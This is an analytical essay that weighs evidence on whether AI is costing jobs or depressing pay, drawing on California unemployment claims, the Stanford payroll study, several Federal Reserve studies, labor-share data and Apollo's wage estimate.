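### Unemployment claims in California

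California offers an early look at layoffs because many AI companies and their customers are there. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) combines unemployment insurance claims with scores for how exposed each claimant's occupation is to AI. The state's employment department helped develop the tracker, which the researchers update monthly.

A June analysis found no sign of a surge in AI-related layoffs across the state from ChatGPT's release through May 2026. The share of all unemployment claims filed by workers exposed to AI also hadn't risen by a statistically significant amount since before the pandemic. These findings agree with Yale's national results.

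Some groups fared worse. Claims from college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and stayed high, while claims from workers with low exposure hardly changed. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed workers rose sharply and stayed up. They were also particularly high in the information industry and professional services.

This is the pattern one would expect if AI were displacing office workers, and it appears first where people use AI most. But the Bay Area's technology companies were also among those that overhired most during the pandemic, and several, including Meta and Twitter, announced large layoffs in early November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. A statewide average could hide either effect. Researchers are also more likely to find a group with an unusual rise if they examine more groups, although these groups are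 obvious places to look.

The tracker's latest figures, for September, show a modest rise from August, within the range of recent fluctuations. Averaged over three months, claims from workers in highly exposed occupations fell by 4.4%, to about 49,900, when Hyman and colleagues defined exposure by what AI could potentially do. Claims fell by 9.1%, to about 65,300, when they defined it by what people have been observed doing with AI.

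These falls are evidence against an accelerating wave of layoffs, but they are weak evidence about hiring. New graduates who cannot find a first job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance because they have no recent earnings. Most freelancers cannot claim it either. An illustrator whom a design agency stops using because it now has an image generator will probably never appear in the tracker.

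### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so companies have blamed AI for about 0.3% of these job losses.

The true number of AI-related layoffs could be higher or lower than the reported number, because companies choose what reason to give. Investors would rather hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that its products are not selling. Marc Andreessen has argued that large companies are badly overstaffed and that AI gives them a convenient excuse to cut jobs.

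He has a point about technology companies. Meta, whose board Andreessen joined in 2008, grew from about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 to 87,000 in September 2022. It then announced 21,000 job cuts within six months, most of them before AI could do much of its employees' work. A company that had grown that quickly could make the same cuts today and attribute them to AI, and outsiders couldn't tell whether AI was the reason.

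But companies can also have reasons to hide AI's role, because announcing that software has replaced people can anger staff and politicians. Some reductions also don't count as layoffs, because companies just don't replace people who leave. The Swedish payments company Klarna stopped hiring in 2023, and its workforce shrank from about 4,500 to 3,500 in a year as people left. Its chief executive credited AI. Klarna later resumed hiring for customer service because quality had suffered, so even a sincere claim that AI has replaced workers can be premature.

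Andreessen's argument also casts doubt on George's evidence from earnings calls, in which George found eight mentions of augmentation for every mention of substitution. If executives say "AI" when they mean "we hired too many people", their other statements about AI deserve the same suspicion.

### Construction

The jobs AI has created are easier to see in construction. Seven months after the essay came out, Goldman estimated that 319,000 extra construction jobs were linked to data centers, which supports George's footnote about "hard-hat jobs".

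Some of those workers would have had jobs anyway. With unemployment at 4%, a contractor who needs two hundred electricians for a data center will hire many of them away from housing or factory projects. The economy then gains fewer than two hundred jobs, although the electricians probably earn more. Data center construction could also decline quickly. George expects the demand for skilled trades to last until at least 2030, but PBS News reported in November that there were growing questions about whether the AI boom could continue.

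George goes further and says there is a good argument that, outside health care, AI investment is "the only jobmaker in town". This fits poorly with his theory, which predicts that cheaper thinking will create work across the economy. If almost nobody except hospitals and data center builders is hiring, that has not happened yet. But the claim is probably exaggerated. Even if all 319,000 construction jobs were new, they would equal only about 7% of the 4.4 million jobs the economy has added outside white-collar work since April 2023.

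### Software and product jobs

George's most testable prediction is about software developers. He wrote in May that job postings for them had been rising since the beginning of 2025 and "at this rate" would pass their pre-pandemic level in less than two years. That implies a full recovery by about May 2028, so the prediction cannot be proven wrong before then.

The job site Indeed publishes the usual measure, an index that sets postings on 1 February 2020 at 100. In July 2025, its economists put technology postings 36% below their level in early 2020, which corresponds to an index of 64. From there, postings would have to rise by 56% to reach 100. The time this takes is simple to work out:

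months to recovery = (100 − current index) / monthly gain in points

From 64, recovery would take three years at one point a month, or two years at 1.5 points a month. From 75, a two-year recovery would take a little over one point a month. Anyone can use the formula to check whether the recovery is on schedule, but a straight line drawn from a low point is a weak basis for a forecast because postings for software developers have rarely followed one for long. They more than doubled between early 2020 and early 2022 and then lost all of that gain.

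Even if postings pass 100, George would still need to show that AI was the reason. He admits that it is "probably too soon to tell". Interest rates have fallen since 2023. From 2022, American tax law also required companies to spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it at once, which made developers more expensive to employ. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States. One would expect hiring to recover after that date with or without AI.

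The labor market as a whole also picked up. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, a review of weekly data that include Indeed's postings, the economist Berger (2026) saw mounting evidence in September that the year's recovery had regained momentum. His 22 October review, *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)*, found the data a little weaker than in September but still stronger than two or three months earlier. When employers in general are hiring more, some of the rise in software postings reflects that broader increase.

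George makes a similar argument about product managers, who decide what a software team should build. He cites figures from the newsletter writer Lenny Rachitsky showing more job openings for them than at any time since 2022. George argues that if AI simply replaced thinking, companies would need fewer engineers or fewer product managers, but demand for both is rising. But he attributes the earlier collapse in these openings to interest rates and does not consider whether lower rates explain much of the rebound.

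Still, the recovery is evidence against one pessimistic prediction, that AI would make developers unnecessary as soon as it could write good code. Coding is the office task that AI does best, but companies have not stopped looking for developers. Either companies want much more software now that it is cheaper, as George believes, or developers still do a lot that AI can't, or both.

Job postings are also an imperfect measure of employment. Companies leave up postings they have no urgent plan to fill, and one posting may cover several hires. A company that replaces ten departing developers with five new ones posts openings while its team shrinks. George's case would be stronger if he compared the number of developers employed now with the number before the pandemic.

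He also says AI may have "single-handedly saved" San Francisco's office market. AI companies have rented a lot of office space there. But over much of the same period, Bay Area workers who are highly exposed to AI filed an unusually high number of unemployment claims, so office rentals are a poor measure of how the region's office workers are doing.

### What a null result can tell us

George presents one chart as the most succinct view of AI's effect. According to its caption, there is "still no statistically significant relationship" between AI and unemployment or employment growth. That means researchers could not distinguish the effect from chance, but there could still be one. Baslandze and colleagues wrote that the job losses their executives expected for 2026 would probably be hard to detect in national statistics. If all 502,000 affected workers became unemployed, the unemployment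 rate would rise by 0.3 percentage points, which an ordinary change in interest rates or consumer spending could easily hide.

The data are strong enough to rule out the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment. If AI had put five million Americans out of work, it would have added about 3 percentage points to the unemployment rate, and Yale's researchers would have seen exposed occupations shrinking fast.

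Drawing conclusions about the future is much harder, partly because AI has changed since most of the evidence was collected. The three business surveys ended in January 2026, when METR's time horizon for the best models was about 5 hours. By November it had reached 27 hours on a new set of tasks. The executives in the four-country survey were also describing the previous three years, which began around the launch of ChatGPT. For most of that period, their companies had access only to systems far weaker than today's. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, who worked on that survey, pointed out in July in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (2026) that their data were already about six months old, and they planned an update.

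The null result also does little to settle the dispute between George and his opponents, because most of them expected it. Amodei wrote in January that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. Narayanan expects change to take decades. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise until shortly before they collapse.

By a rough calculation, such a result should change people's minds only slightly. Suppose the chance of finding no clear effect by the end of 2026 is 95% if George is right and 80% if Amodei is right. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should now put the probability that George is right at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. Finding no clear effect in 2029, after companies had given AI most of their office work, would be much stronger evidence. The chance of that result might be only 10% if Amodei is right, which would raise the probability that George is right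 to about 90%.

Pessimists, likewise, cannot treat stable employment figures as a sign that collapse is near. A forecast of job losses becomes less credible each year that AI improves and spreads without causing them. In 2026, though, AI improved much faster than companies reorganized around it, and the employment figures mostly reflect what companies did with older models.

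## Are young workers in exposed jobs losing out?

George concedes that people starting their careers may be doing badly even though national totals look healthy. Researchers at Stanford University, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and the Census Bureau all found that entry-level jobs with high AI exposure are getting harder to find, which George calls the "one notable exception" to his evidence. He replies that entry-level work has grown where AI augments workers, and that unemployment among young software engineers has returned to its trend.

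### The Stanford payroll study

The Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) has received the most attention. It used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The records cover millions of workers, enough to follow one age group in one type of occupation, and they show changes in a firm's workforce within weeks.

The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could take over each occupation's tasks. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group. Between late 2022 and September 2025, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%, while the number of older workers in them rose by 6% to 9%.

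Fortune (2026) gave a larger figure in its report on George's essay, a 16% relative decline. That figure compares exposed jobs with less exposed ones at the same firm, to allow for shocks such as a fall in sales. Suppose a retailer employs 50 young people in exposed jobs and 50 in less exposed ones. Sales fall, and it cuts both groups to 40. The relative decline is zero, so the cuts count as an effect of falling sales, not of AI. If the retailer instead cuts the exposed group to 35 and the other to 40, the relative decline is 12.5%, because 35 is 12.5% less than 40. But the figure doesn't show why the retailer cut the exposed group more. Managers may have bought AI software, or decided that junior staff who work from home learn too slowly.

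### Why a relative decline is not a count of lost jobs

An August update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extended the data to June 2026 and switched to a simpler measure that doesn't adjust for shocks to each firm. Since November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed groups at the start, there were now about 89, which is about 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if their employment had grown as fast as in the other groups.

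The same 19% can describe very different situations, as three invented towns show.

| | Young people in exposed jobs | Young people in other jobs | Relative decline | Change in total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 100 → 81 | 100 → 100 | 19% | −19 |
| Town B | 100 → 89 | 100 → 110 | 19% | −1 |
| Town C | 100 → 105 | 100 → 130 | 19% | +35 |

In Town C, exposed jobs grew, but more slowly than other jobs. The ADP figures look most like Town B. The two most exposed groups of occupations employed about 57% of the sample's young workers in 2022. Growth in other occupations made up for most of the jobs lost in these two groups, so total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%.

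The 11% fall does not mean that 11% of these workers lost their jobs. Young workers in exposed jobs left their employers less often than before, but firms hired fewer newcomers, which opened the gap. Base pay hardly diverged. Workers also age out of the group being measured, since someone who was 24 in November 2022 was 27 or 28 by June 2026. George suggests that this "aging in place" may explain part of the problem, but the researchers found no meaningful change in how quickly exposed workers grew out of the age group.

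### What the update weakened

By the simpler measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The 16% figure comes from a different method, so it isn't comparable with the 19%.

The comparison within firms has become less convincing. In the study's first version, from August 2025, it showed a relative decline of about 11% in the most exposed group. The researchers have since improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. With the same rules for selecting firms, the latest data show a decline of about 5%, which could easily be chance. With looser rules, the decline is about 7% and statistically significant. The second most exposed group shows a decline of 11% or 12% under both sets of rules. If AI is the cause, it is odd that this group did worse than the most exposed one, though the estimates are imprecise.

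Adjusting for education also makes a large difference to the estimate. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. When the researchers adjusted for each occupation's share of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halved, from about 18 percentage points to 9. It is hard to say which figure is better, because if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect.

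The researchers suspect that AI replaces knowledge learned from courses and textbooks. New graduates have mostly this kind of knowledge, while a 45-year-old colleague has also learned things from experience, such as how to calm an angry client. To test this idea, the researchers had an OpenAI model rate how much 7,514 job titles rely on each kind of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, but that link also disappeared once the researchers allowed for education.

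Firms in the ADP sample tend to be larger than the typical US firm and to employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey of households. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by about 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the survey, and the margin of error for the survey figure includes zero. Part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses.

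In professional services, information and finance, the two sources show similar gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree most about education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing much better than those in the least exposed. This would fit George's view that workers move to where the demand is. For example, a graduate who can't find an accounting job at a bank may find one at a hospital.

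### What the Dallas Fed and the Census Bureau found

Economists at the Dallas Fed used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They found that the employment share of workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. The shares for other groups held steady or rose. Workers aged 20 to 24 are only about 9% of the labor force, so even if the whole 0.9-point fall had turned into unemployment, the national unemployment rate would have risen by less than 0.1 point.

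*Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) attributes most of the decline to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce, as students do when they graduate, rather than to layoffs. This matches the Stanford finding about hiring and comes from a nationally representative sample.

Lee Tucker's Census Bureau study, *You're (not) Hired* (April 2026), uses records that employers file for unemployment insurance, which cover nearly all private-sector jobs. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Tucker also found fewer young people entering exposed work, and little sign that interest rates explained it. But the records list workers' industry, not their occupation, so a receptionist and a programmer at the same software company get the same exposure score.

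George's phrase "to varying degrees" is fair. The three studies agree on the direction, and only the ADP data show a very large effect.

### Has entry-level work grown where AI augments?

George's first reply was accurate when he made it. The Stanford researchers had used Anthropic's data on Claude conversations, which distinguish between people handing a task over to AI and working on it with AI. In the November 2025 version of their paper, young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand over tasks and grew in those where use is most "augmentative".

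Only the first half of that result has held up well. In the August update, occupations that rank one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10% lower employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds. An equal increase in augmentation made no clear difference for this age group. The estimate is +1.6% with Anthropic's data from March 2025 and −1.0% with later data, and neither differs reliably from zero. Augmentation was associated with gains of about 2% for workers aged 41 to 49. In October, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the main results every month, also showed no clear relationship between augmentation and young people's employment.

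So augmentation seems to help people who already have experience, like the senior designer in Jasmine Sun's example, but not the junior illustrator. The measure also doesn't show whether companies hire fewer beginners because augmentation saves time.

George adds that entry-level jobs grew where AI has no impact. This part of his reply is better supported, since young people's employment rose by about 10% in the three less exposed groups of occupations.

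### Are young software engineers recovering?

George says in a footnote that "entry-level casualties appear to be recovering", because unemployment among young software engineers has returned to trend. He infers that those who lost their jobs found work elsewhere. That may be true, but it would not mean that entry-level software jobs have come back. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab still reported large declines in the number of developers aged 22 to 25 in October, and growth among older ones.

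Unemployment can return to normal while an occupation shrinks, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. Suppose a city has 1,000 young software engineers, 40 of them out of work, a rate of 4%. Companies then hire fewer graduates for three years. Some engineers age out of the group, others become teachers or salespeople, and the group shrinks to 750, of whom 30 are out of work, which is still 4%. A computer science graduate who has never held a software job and now works in a café isn't counted in that rate.

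The rate for such a narrow group is also very uncertain if it comes from a household survey. If the survey reaches only 50 young software engineers in a month, one more person out of work raises the rate by 2 percentage points.

### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

The best-known counterargument is that young workers' troubles began too early for AI to have caused them. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two Google economists, call the AI diagnosis "flawed". As Brookings summarizes their paper, job postings did fall more in exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. That timing fits better with the rise in interest rates, which began in March. Morgan Frank and co-authors found much the same.

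Job postings are a good way to date the start of a hiring slowdown. A company that decides in June to stop hiring can take down its postings the same week, but its workforce shrinks only as people leave. Employment figures alone could therefore make a slowdown that began in the summer of 2022 look as if it began with ChatGPT's release.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) answered this in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They found that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have low AI exposure, and that exposed young workers fell behind in both rate-sensitive and less sensitive occupations. In the August update, allowing for interest rates reduced the gap between the most and least exposed groups only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points.

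This answer is only as reliable as the measure of sensitivity to interest rates, which uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. It may miss how expensive borrowing affected office jobs in 2022. The researchers' better argument is that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

In February, they also acknowledged that once they allowed for shocks to each firm, the decline became notable only in 2024. They accepted that factors other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford policy brief, finds 2024 a more plausible date for AI's effect to begin, because models could do little in 2022 and far more people used them two years later. But that date comes from the comparison within firms, whose results weakened in August.

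The pandemic further complicates the timing. Office workers kept their jobs in 2020 while restaurants and shops closed, so exposed young workers gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed ones. They had lost this advantage by November 2022 and have fallen about 17 points further behind since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably argue that a return to normal would have stopped in 2022, but the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT. Exposed workers lost about 0.45 points a month between mid-2020 and November 2022 and about 0.4 points a month afterwards. The cause may have changed from restaurants reopening to AI, but we can't tell when from the trend alone.

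The other main explanation is remote work. The Harvard economist David Deming dates the fall in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT's release and blames remote work, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). OPB also cites a New York Fed analysis, which found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment. Junior analysts learn a lot by sitting next to senior ones, so they are worth less to a company whose senior analysts work from home.

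Remote work and AI exposure are hard to separate because they affect many of the same jobs. Using online career profiles, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that AI exposure explained much less once they accounted for remote work. The Stanford researchers applied Lambert and Schindler's method to payroll records and got the opposite result, with AI exposure mattering more. It is still unclear which explanation is better.

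Young people would also suffer in any economy where companies keep their staff but rarely hire, because newcomers depend entirely on hiring. CIO Dive reports that two St. Louis Fed researchers, William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, attribute most of the problem to this lack of hiring. The employment rate of 18-to-24-year-olds fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, with no comparable fall among older workers. Rodgers and Kassens give AI a "narrow, early and age-specific" role. Weak hiring explains why the young do worse than the old, but it doesn't as easily explain why young people in exposed jobs do worse than other young people.

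### Evidence from the summer and fall of 2026

The payroll data still look bad for young workers in exposed jobs. According to ADP Research, their employment was 4.3% lower in June than a year earlier, and 3% lower in July. By Richardson's count in *Canaries Dashboard*, employment has fallen year over year for 34 months in a row, from October 2023 through July.

The best evidence for George's view came in September. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They chose June, July and August 2026 because new graduates look for work then, and because they thought this might be the first summer when enough workplaces used AI for its effects to show. They compared it with the previous four summers because unemployment in this group is normally nearly two percentage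 points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

Fairlie and Wu found no spike in young graduates' unemployment. They also checked whether it had risen more than unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree, and found no significant relative increase against either group. If the rate for young graduates rose from 7% to 8%, for example, while the rate for older graduates rose from 2.5% to 3%, the relative increase would be half a point.

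Most usefully, they also counted graduates whom the official unemployment rate leaves out because they want a job but haven't looked for one in the past four weeks. Including these "sidelined unemployed" added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but it still didn't rise significantly in 2026. Across occupations, they found some evidence of a link between remote work and higher unemployment, as Deming would expect.

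This counts against the claim that AI has already shut graduates out of work, though Fairlie and Wu could have missed a moderate effect. If a survey includes 1,000 recent graduates and 8% are unemployed, the margin of error is about plus or minus 1.7 percentage points, so a true rise to 9% could easily go undetected. Fairlie and Wu also compared the job market only with recent summers, so their results don't show whether it was good. SIEPR, citing New York Fed figures, notes that unemployment among recent graduates was already 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

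The Cleveland Fed study from November is less reassuring. Kaymak traced higher unemployment in exposed occupations to slower job finding, and unemployment in these occupations has risen especially among young workers since late 2022. George writes in a footnote that graduates have been finding jobs more easily while people without degrees find it harder, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were replacing entry-level office work. Graduates are more likely to work in exposed occupations, so Kaymak's result makes George's claim harder to believe for the whole period, although graduates' prospects could have improved for a few months before the essay appeared.

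Slower job finding isn't limited to beginners. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, a Richmond Fed study, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found that job-finding rates fell more in exposed occupations and also among people with stable employment histories. But in their companion study, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they attribute about half of the total decline since mid-2023 to workers with low exposure. They call AI exposure an important factor but not the dominant one. In a newer Dallas Fed article, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, Smith (2026) goes further, writing that evidence suggests AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it does more efficiently than people.

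### How far the studies can be reconciled

Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things in different groups.

| Study | Group | Outcome | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22–25, at firms that use ADP | Employment in exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | 19% gap |
| Atkinson and Yamco | Ages 20–24, national survey | Employment in exposed jobs | November 2022 | Small decline |
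| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates aged 22–25, national survey | Unemployment | Earlier summers and other groups | No significant rise |
| Kaymak | Workers by occupation | Unemployment | Less exposed jobs | Larger rise, especially for the young |

Employment in exposed jobs can fall well behind employment in other jobs without unemployment rising. Suppose that in one year's class of 100 graduates, 60 take exposed jobs, 34 take other jobs and 6 are unemployed. A few years later, 54 take exposed jobs, 40 take other jobs and 6 are unemployed. Exposed jobs have fallen by 10% and other jobs have grown by 18%, so by the Stanford measure exposed jobs are 23% below where they would be had they grown as fast as other jobs. Yet only six people ended up in different work. The change looks large because the measure counts each of them twice, once as a loss in exposed jobs and once as a gain elsewhere. Whether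 those six are worse off depends on what they do instead. A would-be analyst who becomes a nurse may be happy, while one who waits tables has probably lost several years' worth of pay rises.

Kaymak and Fairlie and Wu both study unemployment, but they probably capture different people. Kaymak sorts the unemployed by occupation, which normally means their last job, so graduates who have never had a job are probably left out. Fairlie and Wu include those graduates but don't separate people seeking exposed jobs from future nurses and teachers. If 25-year-old former programmers took six months to find work, the effect would be clear in Kaymak's results but very small in Fairlie and Wu's. The difference between people who have already worked and new entrants also helps explain why the Dallas Fed traced the fall in employment to fewer people entering from outside the workforce, while Kaymak traced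 the rise in unemployment to slower job searches.

The comparison group matters too. EPI's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not the cause of rising unemployment among young people, because it has risen for those both with and without degrees. Comparing the two groups removes problems they share, such as weak hiring in general. But it would also remove part of AI's effect if AI were taking customer service jobs from young people who never went to college. The Stanford researchers did find that jobs had declined in exposed occupations with few graduates.

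Some of the conflict remains. The ADP data show a much larger gap than the American Community Survey even when both measure employment at the same ages. Kaymak's finding also conflicts with SIEPR's figures for workers of all ages, which show that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed. Researchers use different exposure scores, and Brookings points out that some clerical jobs rank high for what AI could do but low for how much workers use it. Moving those jobs between exposure groups can change a result.

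Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would track everyone's employment at frequent intervals and include their age and occupation. American researchers do not have such data. Unemployment insurance records cover almost everyone but omit occupations, and the monthly household survey includes occupations but reaches too few young people in any one occupation.

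## Could people keep working and still fall behind?

George begins his essay by calling the panic about a "permanent underclass" the lump-of-labor fallacy with "updated branding". But that fallacy concerns the amount of work, and a country with plenty of work can still have an underclass, so George could be right about unemployment and wrong about the underclass. For example, every adult in a town could have a job, but if wages have not risen in twenty years and a few hundred families own the land and the companies, hardly anyone can move up.

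### How people with jobs could lose ground

Someone can accept David Oks's optimistic argument, that people and AI together will produce more than AI alone, and still ask what the jobs will pay and who will own the AI. Wages could stagnate because software does the part of a job that used to take skill. If a paralegal earned $35 an hour for knowing how to search case law, that skill is worth less once anyone in the office can do the search. She also loses bargaining power if other firms in town have stopped hiring paralegals, because her employer no longer worries that she will leave. Most of the savings then go to the firm's partners and the company that supplies the software.

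In an essay at the end of 2025, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued that in the past, people who accumulated capital needed workers to use it, which pushed wages up and the return on further investment down. If machines can do the work, they argued, accumulating capital no longer has these effects, and those who save the most can take an ever larger share. They thought only steep, internationally coordinated taxes on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme.

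For most people, wages are also the only way to acquire capital. A household that starts with nothing and invests $10,000 of its pay each year, at a real return of 5%, will have about $664,000 after thirty years. If its pay had only covered the bills, it would still have nothing, even if both adults had worked the whole time. In the United States, the richest tenth of households already own nearly nine-tenths of the stocks that households hold, and the poorer half own about 1%.

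### The labor share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labor's share of output in nonfarm businesses at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The share was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century, and most of the decline came before ChatGPT. Economists blame foreign competition, the market power of large companies and earlier automation, among other causes, so the low share is not evidence that AI has already shifted income to owners. But the decline does show that labor's share can fall a long way while nearly everyone who wants a job has one.

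Average pay is the labor share multiplied by output per worker, so pay does not have to fall when the labor share does. The following table shows what happens if AI raises output per worker by 20%.

| | Before | Labor share falls to 50% | Labor share falls to 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Labor share | 54% | 50% | 45% |
| Average pay | 54 | 60 | 54 |
| Income to owners, per worker | 46 | 60 | 66 |

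In the middle column, workers earn 11% more and owners get 30% more. In the last column, workers earn the same as before and owners get 43% more. The shift toward owners is much larger in Restrepo's model, where labor's share of income tends toward zero. Whether workers in the middle column have "fallen behind" depends on what they compare themselves with. They can buy more food and clothes than before, but they may be outbid by richer buyers for a house near good schools.

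### Would the rich spend enough, and would wages follow?

George predicts that spending by the newly rich will create service jobs. He bases this on an earlier boom, which he says caused a "massive ramp in median wages" and left everyone better off. He doesn't say when the boom happened, but he describes services that were technically possible well before the 1990s and needed richer customers.

Median pay did rise in the late 1990s, after adjusting for inflation. But unemployment was falling to about 4%, and employers had to compete for workers, which explains the rise more simply than spending by the rich does. Over a longer period, the median full-time worker gained little. Weekly earnings bought about as much in 2014 as in 1979, although output per hour had grown by well over half. This comparison somewhat understates workers' gains because it leaves out health insurance and other benefits,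 and because the usual price index probably overstates inflation. Even so, the rich became much richer in those decades without a massive ramp in median wages.

A rising median does not show that everyone gained. In a company of eleven, the median goes up if the middle worker gets a raise, even if the five below her take pay cuts.

### Acharya's answer

Anish Acharya, George's colleague at the firm, based his argument on access to AI rather than on spending in a September interview with Lenny Rachitsky, *Why companies are becoming a series of loops* (Lenny's Newsletter). According to 华尔街见闻's *a16z合伙人深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese report and transcript of the interview, Acharya thinks AI lets people do things they never learned the skills for, such as making software without knowing how to program or making music without playing an instrument. He expects ambition and judgment, rather than these skills,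 to become scarce. He also describes Kavak, a used-car company in Mexico that gives all its staff, including mechanics, a six-week course in the new tools and then their own AI agent.

Acharya contrasts this with the previous generation of technology companies, which depended on network effects. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, so one company tends to win the whole market. The wider competition he sees in AI helps his case, because it keeps prices down and leaves more of the savings to customers.

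But being able to use a tool doesn't mean you can earn a living with it. Suppose a school secretary builds a good timetable app in a weekend. Thousands of other people can do the same, so schools can get such software cheaply and won't pay her much for it. Her skill would be worth more if it were harder to acquire, which is why programmers earned so much. Kavak's mechanics may get more done with their agents, but whether they earn more depends on how easily they could take what they've learned to a competitor.

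Acharya also points out that AI spreads slowly, and says that life in the small town where he grew up had hardly changed when he visited last summer. Slow adoption is a fair reason to doubt a sudden collapse in jobs, but it is less reassuring about an underclass, because a town that barely uses AI may also miss out on the gains.

### Apollo's finding of lower pay

In July 2026, the investment firm Apollo published the estimate that has done the most to shift attention from jobs to pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found that real wage growth had been 6.7% lower in occupations highly exposed to AI since 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) summarized the finding as people keeping their jobs but earning less.

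Edlich and Slok used government wage data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They measured exposure by what people do with Claude rather than by what AI could do in theory. They counted an occupation as highly exposed if people had used Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. Only 11 occupations qualified, among them computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers. About 5.8 million people work in these 11 occupations.

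The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose average real pay rises from $30.00 to $30.50 an hour in exposed jobs and from $30.00 to $32.50 in other jobs. Exposed workers got a small raise, but their pay is about 6% below where it would be if it had kept up. Edlich and Slok's equation is

log(real wage) = occupation effect + year effect + β × (exposed occupation, 2023 or later)

The occupation effect removes permanent differences, such as programmers earning more than clerks, and the year effect removes changes that affect everyone. They estimate the remaining difference, β, at −0.0667, which means that pay in exposed occupations averaged about 6.5% less in 2023 to 2025 than the comparison predicts. This is a difference in the level of pay, although the paper and Axios both describe it as slower growth. A reader who took it to mean 6.7 points less growth a year would expect a gap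 of about 20% after three years.

### Problems with the Apollo estimate

The result depends heavily on the score an occupation needs to count as highly exposed. With a cutoff of only 0.4, the wage effect shrinks to −1.9%. With a cutoff of 0.6, it is −1.7%, which could be chance. The strictest definition gives the smallest effect, although Edlich and Slok say that stricter definitions capture harder-hit workers.

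Seven of the 11 occupations have exposure scores above 0.6. The other four are statistical assistants, software testers, financial analysts and database architects. Including them changes the estimate from −1.7% to −6.7%, so pay in those four would have to be roughly 15% lower than expected. The government did not publish separate wages for software testers or database architects until 2021, so there is little earlier data for comparison.

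A simpler explanation may be that −6.7% is the difference between an occupation with an exposure score of 0 and one with a score of 1. Edlich and Slok also report an estimate for blue-collar workers, though none of the 11 highly exposed occupations is blue-collar. They could not have produced that estimate by comparing those occupations with the rest, so they probably used the exposure score itself, and they may have done the same in the main calculation. If so, the realistic difference would be about 3%, because no occupation scores above 0.75, and the 11 exposed occupations average about 0.63 while the typical occupation scores 0.17.

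The paper's own list of occupations also gives a milder picture. Real pay fell by 6.1% for computer programmers, but it rose by 2.6% for customer service representatives, 3.2% for data entry keyers, and 2.1% each for medical records specialists and market research analysts. The average change across all 321 occupations between 2022 and 2024 was a 0.4% rise. If the figures cover the same two years, as they seem to, four of the five most exposed occupations did better than average. Those four could still have lost ground compared with the longer period that the main estimate uses, but in that case some of the loss may have begun before 2023.

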